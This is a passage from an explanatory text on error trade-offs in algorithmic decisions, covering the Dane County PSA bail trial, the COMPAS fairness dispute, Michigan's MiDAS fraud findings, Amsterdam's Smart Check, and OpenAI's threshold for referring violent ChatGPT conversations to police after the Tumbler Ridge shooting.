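Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the overall error rate was the same with and without the PSA, and that neither false alarms nor misses changed by a statistically significant amount. This held for missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes, and for men, women, white and non-white defendants. The judge followed the PSA's recommendations more often when shown them, by 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0), but did not make detectably better decisions.

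### If the score decided alone

The PSA alone didn't decide any case in the trial, so comparing it with a human judge takes another step. The two make the same errors when they agree, so the comparison depends only on the cases where they disagree. They disagreed in 284 of the 943 cases that the judge decided without the PSA.

In 195 of the 284 cases where the judge and the PSA disagreed, the PSA recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond. These defendants had the chance to misbehave, so the outcome is known. In the other 89, the judge set cash bail where the PSA recommended a signature bond, so nobody knows what these defendants would have done on a signature bond. Researchers can only calculate the two extremes, in which all 89 or none of them would have come to court.

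Suppose that 45 of the 195 missed court and 150 came. That rate, 23 per cent, is a little above the 18 per cent for the trial as a whole. Letting the PSA decide would then change the errors as follows:

| | If all 89 would have come to court | If none of the 89 would have come |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Needless cash bail | 61 more | 150 more |
| Signature bonds followed by a missed court date | 45 fewer | 44 more |

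If none of the 89 would have come to court, the PSA makes more errors of both kinds, so the judge is better however the errors are weighed. If all 89 would have come, the PSA prevents 45 misses but adds 61 false alarms. The judge is still better in that case if a needless cash bail is more than 45/61, or about 0.74, times as bad as a missed court date. The judge is therefore better above that ratio whatever the 89 would have done, but at lower ratios the ranking depends on how many of them would have come, which nobody observed.

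Ben-Michael and colleagues did this with the real outcomes and allowed for chance. They also narrowed the range between the extremes by using the other group, where the judge set cash bail against the PSA's advice less often and more of the outcomes are therefore known. For missed court dates, they could conclude that the judge alone was better if a needless cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a miss. For new violent crimes, the figure was 0.35. The ranking therefore depends on how bad one thinks a needless cash bail is:

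| A needless cash bail compared with a miss | When a miss is a missed court date | When a miss is a new violent crime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Twice as bad | Judge better | Judge better |
| Equally bad | Unclear | Judge better |
| A tenth as bad | Unclear | Unclear |

Someone who follows Blackstone's ratio, the legal maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, would prefer the judge. But many people would say that a violent crime is at least ten times as bad as a needless cash bail, and the trial doesn't show whether they should prefer the judge or the PSA. The PSA alone was not clearly better at any ratio between 0.01 and 100. As the example shows, this result was likely because it is hard to prove that the PSA is better when everyone it would have released against the judge's wishes might have misbehaved.

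(The paper's introduction also says that the PSA alone had a significantly higher overall error rate for missed court dates. Overall error counts the two errors equally, and a threshold of 1.63 leaves that comparison unclear.)

The firmest finding is that the PSA alone would have produced more needless cash bail, especially for non-white defendants. This is partly because the formula is strict: it recommended cash bail for 36.5 per cent of the defendants in this group, while the judge set it for 25.2 per cent. Changing the formula to recommend cash bail for only a quarter of defendants would remove some of the false alarms. The comparison therefore tests Dane County's formula as well as how well the PSA separates defendants by risk.

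The same method works for any rule that researchers can apply to the old cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. Llama 3 was also harsher than the judge and made more errors overall. This result is weak evidence about newer models, or about a model that could read the whole case file.

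They also looked for the best way to combine the judge and the PSA. The best rule they found for reducing errors about new crimes was to show the judge the PSA only for defendants with fairly high scores and a flag for violence. That would have cut the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing it.

### Limits of the trial

These results come from interim data. The version that Ben-Michael and colleagues published in September 2025 still describes them as an illustration of the method rather than the trial's final results. The notes to *aihuman*, a software package by Shin, Jiang and Imai, say that nobody should draw substantive conclusions from the data. According to the notes, the data cover half of the cases and half of the follow-up period, although the 2024 paper puts the share of cases at about 40 per cent. A shorter follow-up leaves less time for a released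 defendant to offend, so some misses may count as correct decisions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are less cautious, concluding from the trial that the technology is "far from having a transformative impact on criminal justice". The trial is good evidence against a large benefit from this score in this county, but a small benefit could still appear in the full data. The trial also can't show how judges elsewhere would respond, or what effect a better score would have.

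The definition of an error also ignores whether cash bail would change a defendant's behaviour, because it depends only on how the defendant would behave on a signature bond. Suppose a man would miss court whether or not he had to pay bail. Setting cash bail for him counts as a correct decision, even though it wouldn't get him to court. To account for this, the first analysis of the trial sorted defendants into those whose misconduct cash bail would prevent, those who would misbehave either way and those who would behave well either way. But nobody can see how one person would behave under both decisions, so the sorting needs stronger assumptions. The same difficulty arose with the ovarian tumours, where the harm from a miss depended on how much treatment would have helped.

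A second trial may help show whether the Dane County results apply elsewhere. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a randomised trial in Utah to evaluate the PSA and look for ways to improve it.

### The COMPAS dispute

A score's errors can also fall unevenly across groups. The best-known argument about this concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool from Equivant, formerly Northpointe. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in a Florida county. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated higher-risk. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were more likely to have been rated low-risk. Northpointe replied that a given rating meant about the same chance of rearrest whatever the defendant's race.

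Both claims can be true. Suppose a tool rates 1,000 people in each of two groups. In group A, 500 people would be arrested again if released, and in group B, 300 would.

| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Would be arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right | 70% | 70% |
| Share of real cases flagged | 70% | 70% |
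| Share of the others wrongly flagged | 30% | 13% |

In both groups, 70 per cent of flagged people would be arrested again, so a flag means the same thing in each. Yet someone who would not be arrested again is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A. More people in group A would be arrested again, so group A has more correct flags. Because 30 per cent of flags are wrong in both groups, group A also has more wrong flags. Those wrong flags are spread over a smaller group of people, since only 500 members of group A would not be arrested again, compared with 700 in group B.

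In general, if p is the base rate and PPV is the positive predictive value, then

false alarm rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

where the false alarm rate is the share of people with nothing to find who get a flag. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates, their false alarm rates must differ, unless the tool never raises a false alarm. Raising group B's false alarm rate to 30 per cent would mean 210 wrong flags alongside the 210 correct ones, and a flag in that group would then be right only half the time. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain, the COMPAS controversy led researchers to define several formal measures of fairness and to show that a model can't usually satisfy them all at once.

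One side was asking about people who were flagged, and the other about people who would have stayed out of trouble. Equal predictive values help a judge because a flag is then equally likely to be right whichever group the defendant belongs to. But a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble cares about his chance of being flagged anyway, which is higher in group A. A court could make the false alarm rates equal by setting a higher threshold for flagging people in group A, but it would then treat two people with the same risk differently because of their group. The cost rule sets one threshold for everyone, which leads to unequal false alarm rates whenever the groups' risks differ enough.

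That argument for a single threshold depends on an accurate measure of risk. These tools mostly predict arrests or convictions, and the number of arrests depends partly on where police patrol. If police are quicker to arrest people in one group for the same conduct, part of the difference in base rates comes from policing, and a score that predicts arrests equally well for both groups will overstate how dangerous the more readily arrested group is. Missed court dates are less affected by this problem because the court records them itself.

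Leaving race out of the inputs does not prevent uneven errors across racial groups. Neither COMPAS nor the PSA uses race, but both use age, and Black defendants in American data tend to be younger than white ones. Leaving out a characteristic can even cause errors. Tools that ignore sex can overestimate women's risk of reoffending, according to research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite.

A review of 11 studies found that pretrial tools generally predicted about equally well across racial and ethnic groups, although in three they predicted less well for defendants of colour. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the review relied on the kind of measure Northpointe used in its defence. A comparison of error rates might have been less reassuring.

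### Green and Chen's experiments

In 2019 Ben Green and Yiling Chen published a laboratory study of how people use such scores. Participants, who were not judges, estimated defendants' risk with or without an algorithm's recommendation. Those who had the recommendation predicted better than those who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. This matches the experiments with blurred digits, in which students overruled a cue that was better at the task than they were.

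The recommendation reduced false alarms for both Black and white defendants, but among high-risk defendants its effect on predictions differed by race. A tool's error rates for each group therefore can't show how fair the final decisions will be, because people may follow its advice more readily for one group than for another.

When Imai and colleagues described their trial in 2020, they cited this study as one of the few to examine whether algorithms help people decide. But such experiments are a weak guide to the courtroom. Participants usually see a short list of relevant facts, while a judge also has police reports, lawyers' arguments and the defendant in front of her. In one well-known study, lay people predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS, but they learned immediately whether each answer was right. People did considerably worse in later studies without that feedback, and judges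 don't get it either.

### When judges depart from the score

The tools that judges see are only moderately good at distinguishing higher-risk defendants from lower-risk ones. In a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This leaves judges plenty of room to improve on the score if they have better information, or to do worse if they read too much into irrelevant details.

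Judges often depart from the scores, but frequent overrides don't rule out automation bias. A judge can reject many recommendations and still accept the ones that are wrong, and an override is useful only if it is more often right than the score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi take the departures as evidence that judges don't rely on the scores too heavily. They also report that the influence of a sentencing tool Virginia introduced in 2003 declined over time. They say that judges in the Dane County trial followed the PSA 70 per cent of the time when they saw it, but 70 per cent is the rate of agreement when the judge did not see it.

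Some overrides probably make decisions worse. In the Virginia study, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges' departures from the tool's advice tended to vary with a defendant's age, employment, marital status and race. Black defendants received longer sentences than the advice alone would predict. Stevenson and Doleac also estimated that always following the tool would have led to less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. The legislature may have wanted that balance of errors, since it had introduced the tool to keep low-risk people out of prison.

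A study of bail decisions by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as those with a risk of 48 per cent. The judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people facing a minor charge and to treat low-risk people facing a serious one as dangerous. Stricter judges detained extra people from across the whole range of risk, including many who were unlikely to misbehave, rather than simply using a lower threshold for detention.

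In a simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent, or detention by up to 41.9 per cent. These results may differ from the Dane County result because the algorithm was more complex than the PSA and the researchers could choose its threshold. The simulation also assumed that judges would follow the algorithm. Ashesh Rambachan later analysed the same data and estimated that at least a fifth of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing their decisions only where those mistakes occurred improved results, but replacing every decision had mixed results that depended on the weight given to each type of error.

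Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied how 62 judges overrode an algorithm's recommendations and found that a minority of the judges did better than the algorithm. To find out why, they collected details from the case reports that the algorithm had not used, such as aggravating circumstances and whether the defendant was homeless or lived in another state. These details helped to predict the decisions of the better judges, who were less likely to release people when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct.

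Both groups of judges considered facts beyond the score, as reviewers should, but only one group focused on relevant ones. With 62 judges, the pattern is suggestive at best. Still, instead of just telling judges to use their discretion, a court could show them which facts outside the score have predicted misconduct and which have not.

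## Automated detection of benefit fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency ran a computer system called the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Unlike the Dane County score, which judges used only as advice in making their decisions, MiDAS could accuse someone of unemployment benefit fraud, rule that she had committed it and start collecting the money before anyone looked at the case.

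A false positive here is a finding of fraud against someone who committed none. A false negative is a fraudulent claim that the agency pays without noticing. Most claimants are honest, so false positives can easily outnumber correct findings, as they did in the example of 10,000 cases. In Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns about past automation failures* (2026), law professor Gilman says that because fraud is rare, programmers have little good data to work from, which leads to many errors of both kinds.

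### From mismatched records to a finding of fraud

The fullest account of how MiDAS worked comes from *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit against the agency's officials and contractors. According to a 2020 ruling in the case by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the system compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had told the agency. When the two did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to answer if they dealt with the agency online and 14 if they used the mail. If they missed the deadline, the agency's rules treated them as having lied on purpose.

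Claimants who answered the questionnaire could still be found to have committed fraud. *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases* (Gerdes, 2016) quotes a state audit of the questionnaire, which asked claimants whether they had intentionally given false information and why they had thought they were entitled to benefits. Answering "yes" to the first question led to a finding of fraud. So did answering "no" and then ticking any of three particular reasons, one of which was needing the money. MiDAS could not determine whether someone had meant to deceive the agency, although intent is what separates fraud from a mistake.

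Many of the mismatches came from how the agency calculated weekly wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, while claimants reported them by the week, so the agency often spread the quarterly total evenly over 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks and then loses her job. She claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks and truthfully reports no earnings. Her employer reports $6,500 for the quarter, which the agency averages to $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden wages in all eight weeks.

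Staff could carry out any step except issuing the questionnaire, but they applied the same rules as the computer. It is also hard to tell how much they did. An agency witness testified that an examiner had made the three findings against one claimant, Kristen Mendyk. The log showed that a member of staff had opened the cases, but the later stages were labelled "batch", the term for an automatic step, and had followed within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

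The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, recommended that MiDAS propose a decision for an examiner to check, rather than automate the process fully. The examiner would have needed a manager's approval to depart from the proposal. This resembles Allegheny County's rule for high-scoring families, and it would have made clearing a claimant harder than accusing her. CSG also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalty was too harsh. The staff may have been too lenient, but their reluctance was one of the few checks on false positives.

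### What the accused received

When MiDAS determined that a claimant had committed fraud, she got two notices with the same title and form number. One explained why the agency thought it had overpaid her. The other stated, without giving reasons, that she had misled the agency or concealed information. A third document listed what she owed, which was the overpayment plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. She had 30 days to appeal. After that the agency added interest, and if she did not pay, it could take her tax refunds and part of her wages.

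Much of this happened after people had stopped claiming and had little reason to look at their benefit accounts. Patti Jo Cahoo received benefits until June 2013. The questionnaire appeared in her online account in May 2014, and the fraud finding followed a year later because she had not replied. The agency demanded that she repay $7,095 and pay a $28,380 penalty. She admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails and left its letters unread, so she was partly at fault. However, the questionnaire included no warning that failing to reply would count as fraud, although the consultants had suggested making that clear.

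State auditors examined 60 findings, 46 of which involved people who had not replied to the agency. Those 46 findings covered 22 claimants, who faced penalties totaling $184,795, an average of about $8,400 each. The auditors accepted that the agency had met the official requirements for contacting people, but thought it should have tried harder to reach them before accusing them.

The federal appeals court took a more favourable view of the procedure in June 2023. In its opinion, reproduced in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the court stressed that the four remaining plaintiffs had all received notices and could have appealed through several stages before they lost any money. The judges ruled that the two remaining officials were immune from the suit because no clearly established law had forbidden what they did. They did not decide whether the notices met constitutional requirements.

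### How many findings were wrong

After lawsuits and pressure from Congress, the agency reviewed its fraud findings. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results for 62,784 findings that nobody had appealed:

| | Findings reviewed | Reversed | Upheld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decided by computer | 40,195 | 85% | About 6,000 |
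| Referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | About 12,650 |

Only 15 per cent of the automated findings in Michigan were upheld. The positive predictive value was therefore about the same as in the example of 10,000 cases, but a flag in Michigan led to a bill rather than a review.

Many sources, including the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024), quote a higher figure, 93 per cent, as the system's error rate. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that this figure came from an earlier check of only some of the flagged cases. Both figures are shares of fraud findings, so they don't measure what share of all claimants MiDAS wrongly accused or how much fraud it missed.

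Findings that involved staff were wrong less often than those MiDAS made alone, though more than two in five were still wrong. The difference does not prove that staff corrected the system's errors, because MiDAS did not refer cases to staff at random, and the referred cases may have had stronger evidence to begin with.

The agency says that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. These cases would have been true positives if MiDAS had been used to detect overpayments. They were false positives because the agency treated overpayments as proof of fraud. It was entitled to ask for the money back, but not to demand the penalty.

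*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report on the staff-involved cases, attributes 72 per cent of the reversals to averaged wages. The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging, so the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers did not. Some of these claimants may have been overpaid, or even dishonest, but the agency could no longer show it. In another 15 per cent of reversals, the agency had reached the claimant and learned something new, which it might have learned by phoning before it made the finding.

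### Why the false accusations stayed out of sight

Only 4,955 fraud findings from the period, about 7 per cent of the total, had been resolved through appeals. The agency later reversed about 70 per cent of the findings that nobody appealed, so the lack of appeals was not a sign that the system was accurate. Most of the people who did not appeal had the right to, but many did not learn of the accusation in time, and others could not tell from the notice what they were accused of doing.

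Appeals were also slow. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports that the backlog of all unemployment appeals peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015. An advocate told the station about travelling to hearings, for which claimants had taken time off work, only to have the case against the claimant dismissed.

Prendergast's work on complaints, described earlier, suggests that officials worry most about the error whose victims can complain. The victims in Michigan did complain, but often to people who could do nothing about it. According to a further ruling in 2021 by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the head of the unit that collected debts had no power to stop a collection, and her staff told callers who questioned the finding itself to hang up and ring customer service.

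The state's accounts recorded missed fraud as a loss but false accusations as money owed to the state, and nobody had to estimate how many of those debts were unfounded. According to the Ford School, Michigan adopted MiDAS partly to raise revenue. The state's fund for penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in roughly a year. The agency also cut staff as it automated the work, which left fewer people to notice mistakes.

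The cost rule shows how misleading the agency's accounts could be. Suppose $1,000 of benefits is in dispute and the penalty for fraud is $4,000. If the agency misses a real fraud, the state loses $1,000. If it wrongly accuses someone and collects in full, that person loses $5,000. If a dollar counts the same whoever loses it, the threshold is 5,000 / (5,000 + 1,000), so the agency should make a finding of fraud only when fraud is more than 83 per cent likely. But the agency's accounts record the false accusation as $5,000 of income, which gives it a financial reason to accuse people at any probability.

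That calculation is crude because it leaves out deterrence, which would lower the threshold, and the bankruptcies and ruined credit that false findings caused, which would raise it. Even so, it shows that the size of a penalty should affect how much proof an agency needs. Michigan's agency now warns on its *Fraud* page that people may have to repay up to 1.5 times the benefits they received. On the same assumptions, this lowers the threshold to 60 per cent.

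Stephen Geskey, who headed the agency's policy unit, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that nobody had acted on his advice. The agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, turned off the automatic fraud decisions in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. She still defended the automatic decisions to the Department of Labor, which concluded in November that they had broken federal rules.

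Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on mismatches identified by a computer. In 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million, and a separate class action ended in a $20 million settlement. The Ford School says the people affected had waited nearly nine years for the settlement.

### The case for pursuing missed fraud

Some of the people MiDAS accused had cheated. Gerdes describes a bankruptcy case in which a man received benefits for 102 weeks and certified each week that he was not working, though he had a part-time job with the city of Grand Rapids throughout. He said an agency employee had told him not to report it, but the judge did not believe him. The agency took about two years to rule that it had overpaid him, although Gerdes points out that employers' wage reports should have revealed the problem in about four months.

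A missed case of this kind costs more each week until someone catches it. Early checks can therefore also help honest claimants who have misunderstood the rules, because they will have less to repay. When a criminal claims in someone else's name, that person's own claim may be blocked when she needs it. The money paid out in error came from a fund meant for people who had lost their jobs.

The sums involved in benefit fraud became very large during the pandemic. The US Government Accountability Office verified at least $4.3 billion of unemployment fraud nationwide between March 2020 and March 2022, and said the total could be ten times that or more, according to the Telegram & Gazette's *Billions in COVID jobless claims fraudulent* (2023). Ballotpedia's *Unemployment insurance fraud in Michigan* gives a US Department of Labor figure of $790.4 million for Michigan in the year to March 2021.

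Michigan had by then moved towards the opposite error, missing fraud. An audit reported by Bridge Michigan found that the agency had removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic. Its director at the time, Steve Gray, had earlier run a University of Michigan legal clinic that represented people MiDAS had accused. Claims were arriving in unprecedented numbers from people who needed money at once, so extra checks would also have delayed many valid payments.

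Michigan Public's *Final UIA audit finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that the state's final audit found $245 million in payments to people who should have been barred for specific reasons, such as being in prison. Improper payments also include those caused by honest mistakes and the agency's own errors, so they do not measure fraud. Even the $4.3 billion of verified fraud is based on state agencies' findings. Michigan's review showed how unreliable such findings can be, though the state had stopped making fully automated ones years earlier.

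These estimates leave out benefits that eligible people never received. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General describes improper payments rising sharply while workers waited for their benefits, so both kinds of error can rise together when an agency is overwhelmed. Accusing more people of fraud would not have solved this, because the agencies needed better evidence and enough staff to check it.

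### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam set out to build a fraud detector that would avoid this kind of harm. The Netherlands had reason to be cautious, because its tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The city's model, Smart Check, would score welfare applications and flag those that a caseworker should investigate, whereas a flag in Michigan could lead straight to a penalty. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation of the project in 2025.

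Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose scores people could explain. It also consulted outside experts and a council that represents benefit recipients.

Although the model did not use nationality, in early tests it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers changed the weight of different cases in the training data, and the gap shrank. But when the city tried the model on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants and women more often instead. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers did, but was no better at finding the ones that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the project later that year.

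Amsterdam trained the model on records of past investigations, which cover only people whom staff had chosen to investigate. A correction that evens out the model's errors on those records may not do so among new applicants. The city learned this by retesting the model under real conditions.

One reading is that the safeguards worked. The city had said what it would measure, published the results and stopped when they were poor, before the model was routinely used to handle applications. It also checked for false positives itself, whereas Michigan had left it to the people it accused to discover the errors.

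Critics, including members of the recipients' council, thought the city should not have begun the project. In their view, it treated people who asked for help as suspects, and no adjustment to the model could change that. They also thought the money could have gone towards helping people claim what they were owed. The failed pilot does not settle this argument, since the critics would have objected to an accurate model too. The tests measured how well Smart Check found suspicious applications and could not settle whether the city should look for them. The pilot also does not show that every such model will fail.

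### Looking for people in need

If a city looks for people who qualify for help, the same two mistakes change names:

| | Looking for ineligible people | Looking for eligible people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An eligible person is refused | False positive | False negative |
| An ineligible person is paid | False negative | False positive |

The measures of success also depend on whether the aim is to detect fraud or to find eligible people, so a manager could describe the same decisions as harsh and unreliable or as nearly perfect. Suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 950 are eligible, and the agency refuses 40 of the 50 ineligible applicants and 60 of the eligible ones. If the aim is to detect fraud, the sensitivity is 80 per cent, but only 40 per cent of refusals are right. If the aim is to find eligible people, the sensitivity is about 94 per cent, and about 99 per cent of approvals are right.

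Renaming the errors matters because it affects which cases the agency looks for. It does not by itself change who should be paid. If the harms stay the same, refusing anyone more than 83 per cent likely to be ineligible is the same policy as paying anyone at least 17 per cent likely to be eligible.

A fraud detector examines people who have applied for benefits, so its errors cannot include someone who qualifies but never applies. In a system designed to find people in need, missing that person would be a false negative. Finding them takes different data, such as payroll records showing that a job has ended. Michigan used wage records to look for people who had claimed too much, and an agency could search similar records for people who had claimed too little or nothing.

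MiDAS treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud, but an agency worried about missing people in need would treat it as a reason to phone them. A false positive at this stage does little harm, because it only means a call or letter to someone who turns out not to qualify. The agency can therefore contact people on fairly weak evidence and still ask for proper proof before it pays them.

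The agency would still need to check for fraud. Encouraging doubtful claims can leave people with debts when the agency later asks for its money back, and a campaign to reach more claimants may also attract false claims. But the agency would have to report the eligible people it had missed alongside the money it had wrongly paid. To count either properly, it would need to check some cases its system had not flagged.

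## Reporting threats found in chatbot conversations

Companies that run chatbots search users' conversations for signs of planned violence and report some of what they find to the police. A false positive is a report about someone who was not going to hurt anyone, and a false negative is a failure to report someone who goes on to attack. A private company decides how worrying a conversation must be before it calls the police, whereas in child protection, bail and benefits, a public body decides when to act on a machine's output.

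### The Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two relatives at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town of about 2,400 people in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an education assistant at her former school before killing herself. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had banned her account eight months earlier.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, she had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, explained what the company did next in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon:

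| Stage | Who acted | What happened in June 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flag | Automated system | Picked out the account |
| Review | Staff | Checked whether it broke OpenAI's rules and warranted a referral |
| Ban | OpenAI | Closed the account |
| Referral | OpenAI | Did not tell the police |

OpenAI made no referral because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning", which was its threshold for involving the police.

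The automated flag was correct, since the account belonged to someone who went on to kill. People read the conversations, and OpenAI considered them serious enough for a ban. The miss occurred at the threshold for referral, so a more sensitive detector would not have helped.

Later, OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who come back did fail to catch Van Rootselaar's second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public. O'Leary did not describe what Van Rootselaar had used the second account for, but the ban on the first had left her free to use it.

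People also disagree about who decided against a referral. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees discussed the conversations and that management chose not to alert the police. British Columbia has since sued OpenAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the province alleges that reviewers judged Van Rootselaar a credible risk and recommended a referral, and that OpenAI's leaders declined. The complaint bases this allegation on the Journal's reporting and on whistleblowers, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). If the allegation is true, the reviewers caught the case and OpenAI's leaders overruled them, so training reviewers to be more alert would not have prevented the miss.

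### What OpenAI could have known

The attack came eight months after the ban. Van Rootselaar may have had no definite plan in June 2025. If so, OpenAI was correct that nothing was imminent but still missed a dangerous person. The problem would then be the test, because requiring imminent planning excludes people whose plans form slowly.

OpenAI could see the conversations and, according to the complaint, had a name, an email address and a rough location for the user. Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?* reports that the police had previously seized firearms from her over concerns about her mental health, and that she had been in hospital under the province's Mental Health Act. The site is not a strong source, but if it is right, conversations that looked ambiguous to OpenAI might have alarmed an officer who knew her history. That is a good reason to refer people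 before the company is sure about them, since a referral combines information that neither side has alone.

The same history makes it harder to say what a referral would have achieved. The police already had reason to worry about Van Rootselaar, and she still obtained weapons, including a gun that Gadget Review describes as untraced. British Columbia claims in its lawsuit that "one telephone call" to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) could have prevented the shooting. That is possible, but nobody can know whether a call would have prevented it.

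Outsiders can't judge how clear the warning was, either. OpenAI gave the conversations to the RCMP after the shooting, but the province says the company has refused to show them to provincial officials. The decision in June would look careless if the conversations included a threat against a named school, but more reasonable if they were a series of violent stories, even though the same person wrote them.

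Knowing that she later killed eight people makes any earlier sign seem obvious. The staff had to decide how to respond to everyone who wrote things like this, most of whom presumably never attacked anybody. A fair assessment of the threshold would therefore count the outcomes across all these accounts.

### An invented year of referrals

The following numbers are made up, because OpenAI has not released the real ones. Suppose reviewers examine 50,000 flagged accounts in a year, and 20 belong to people who will attempt a serious attack. The company could use a strict threshold for referrals or a wider one:

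| | Strict threshold | Wider threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future attackers referred | 8 | 14 |
| Future attackers missed | 12 | 6 |
| Other people referred | 200 | 1,000 |
| Share of referrals that are right | 4% | 1.4% |

Few referrals are correct under either threshold, as is usual when looking for something rare. The wider threshold adds 806 referrals, of which six concern future attackers. If Van Rootselaar's account resembled those 806, a reviewer who declined to refer such accounts would have been right 800 times and wrong six times. Those six errors could still be harmful enough to justify referring all 806 people.

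By the cost rule, the change is worthwhile if missing an attacker is more than about 133 times as bad as reporting a harmless person. Many people would accept that ratio for a school shooting. But a referral only helps if the police can use it. If they would stop one in three of the attackers referred to them, the wider threshold prevents two more attacks and adds 800 needless reports, or 400 for each attack prevented.

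The harm a report does also depends on how the police respond. An officer who phones, asks a few questions and closes the file does little harm, but an arrest, or an armed visit to a frightened or mentally ill person, could do a great deal.

With the wider threshold, six attackers still go unreported. So whichever threshold the company uses, journalists will find after some attacks that it had flagged the attacker's account and told nobody. Such a discovery is a good reason to examine the threshold, but it doesn't show whether it should be wider or narrower.

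### The change in policy

On 24 February 2026, two weeks after the shooting, Solomon and other federal ministers met OpenAI's representatives in Ottawa. The ministers expressed "disappointment" that the company had brought no substantial new safety measures, according to Lethbridge News Now's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026). O'Leary's letter followed two days later.

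She wrote that OpenAI had made its referral criteria more flexible, since a user may be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour now helped assess difficult cases. The company promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. She said that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the account it had banned in June 2025.

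O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with experts "several months ago", which was before the shooting, so the attack does not seem to have prompted the company to loosen them. It did lead to further promises and much more public pressure. If the wider criteria were already in use by February, they did not help in this case because staff had closed it under the old ones. O'Leary did not mention any search of earlier cases for ones that would now qualify.

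*Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reported on 5 March that Solomon had asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to have the company look again at every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to refer it to the RCMP. The review might find someone dangerous, and it would also show how many more people the new criteria pick out, which can't be learned from the Tumbler Ridge case alone.

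The assurance that OpenAI would refer the account today should also be treated with some caution, because whoever made that judgment knew what Van Rootselaar had done. OpenAI could test it by mixing her conversations with those of other banned users, removing the names, and asking reviewers who don't recognise the case which users they would refer. The number of harmless users they picked would matter as much as whether they picked her.

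The more flexible criteria lower the referral threshold, while the expert reviewers may make it easier to tell real threats from harmless conversations. The flexible criteria should increase referrals even if the experts add nothing.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes the whole process. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the conversation in context. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or pass the case on for a deeper investigation using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The policy still includes the word "imminent", although O'Leary had said that the company would refer a case in which the attack was eight months away. Reviewers may be reading the word loosely, or they may think that the attacker's conversations suggested a more immediate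 threat.

### Different thresholds for milder actions

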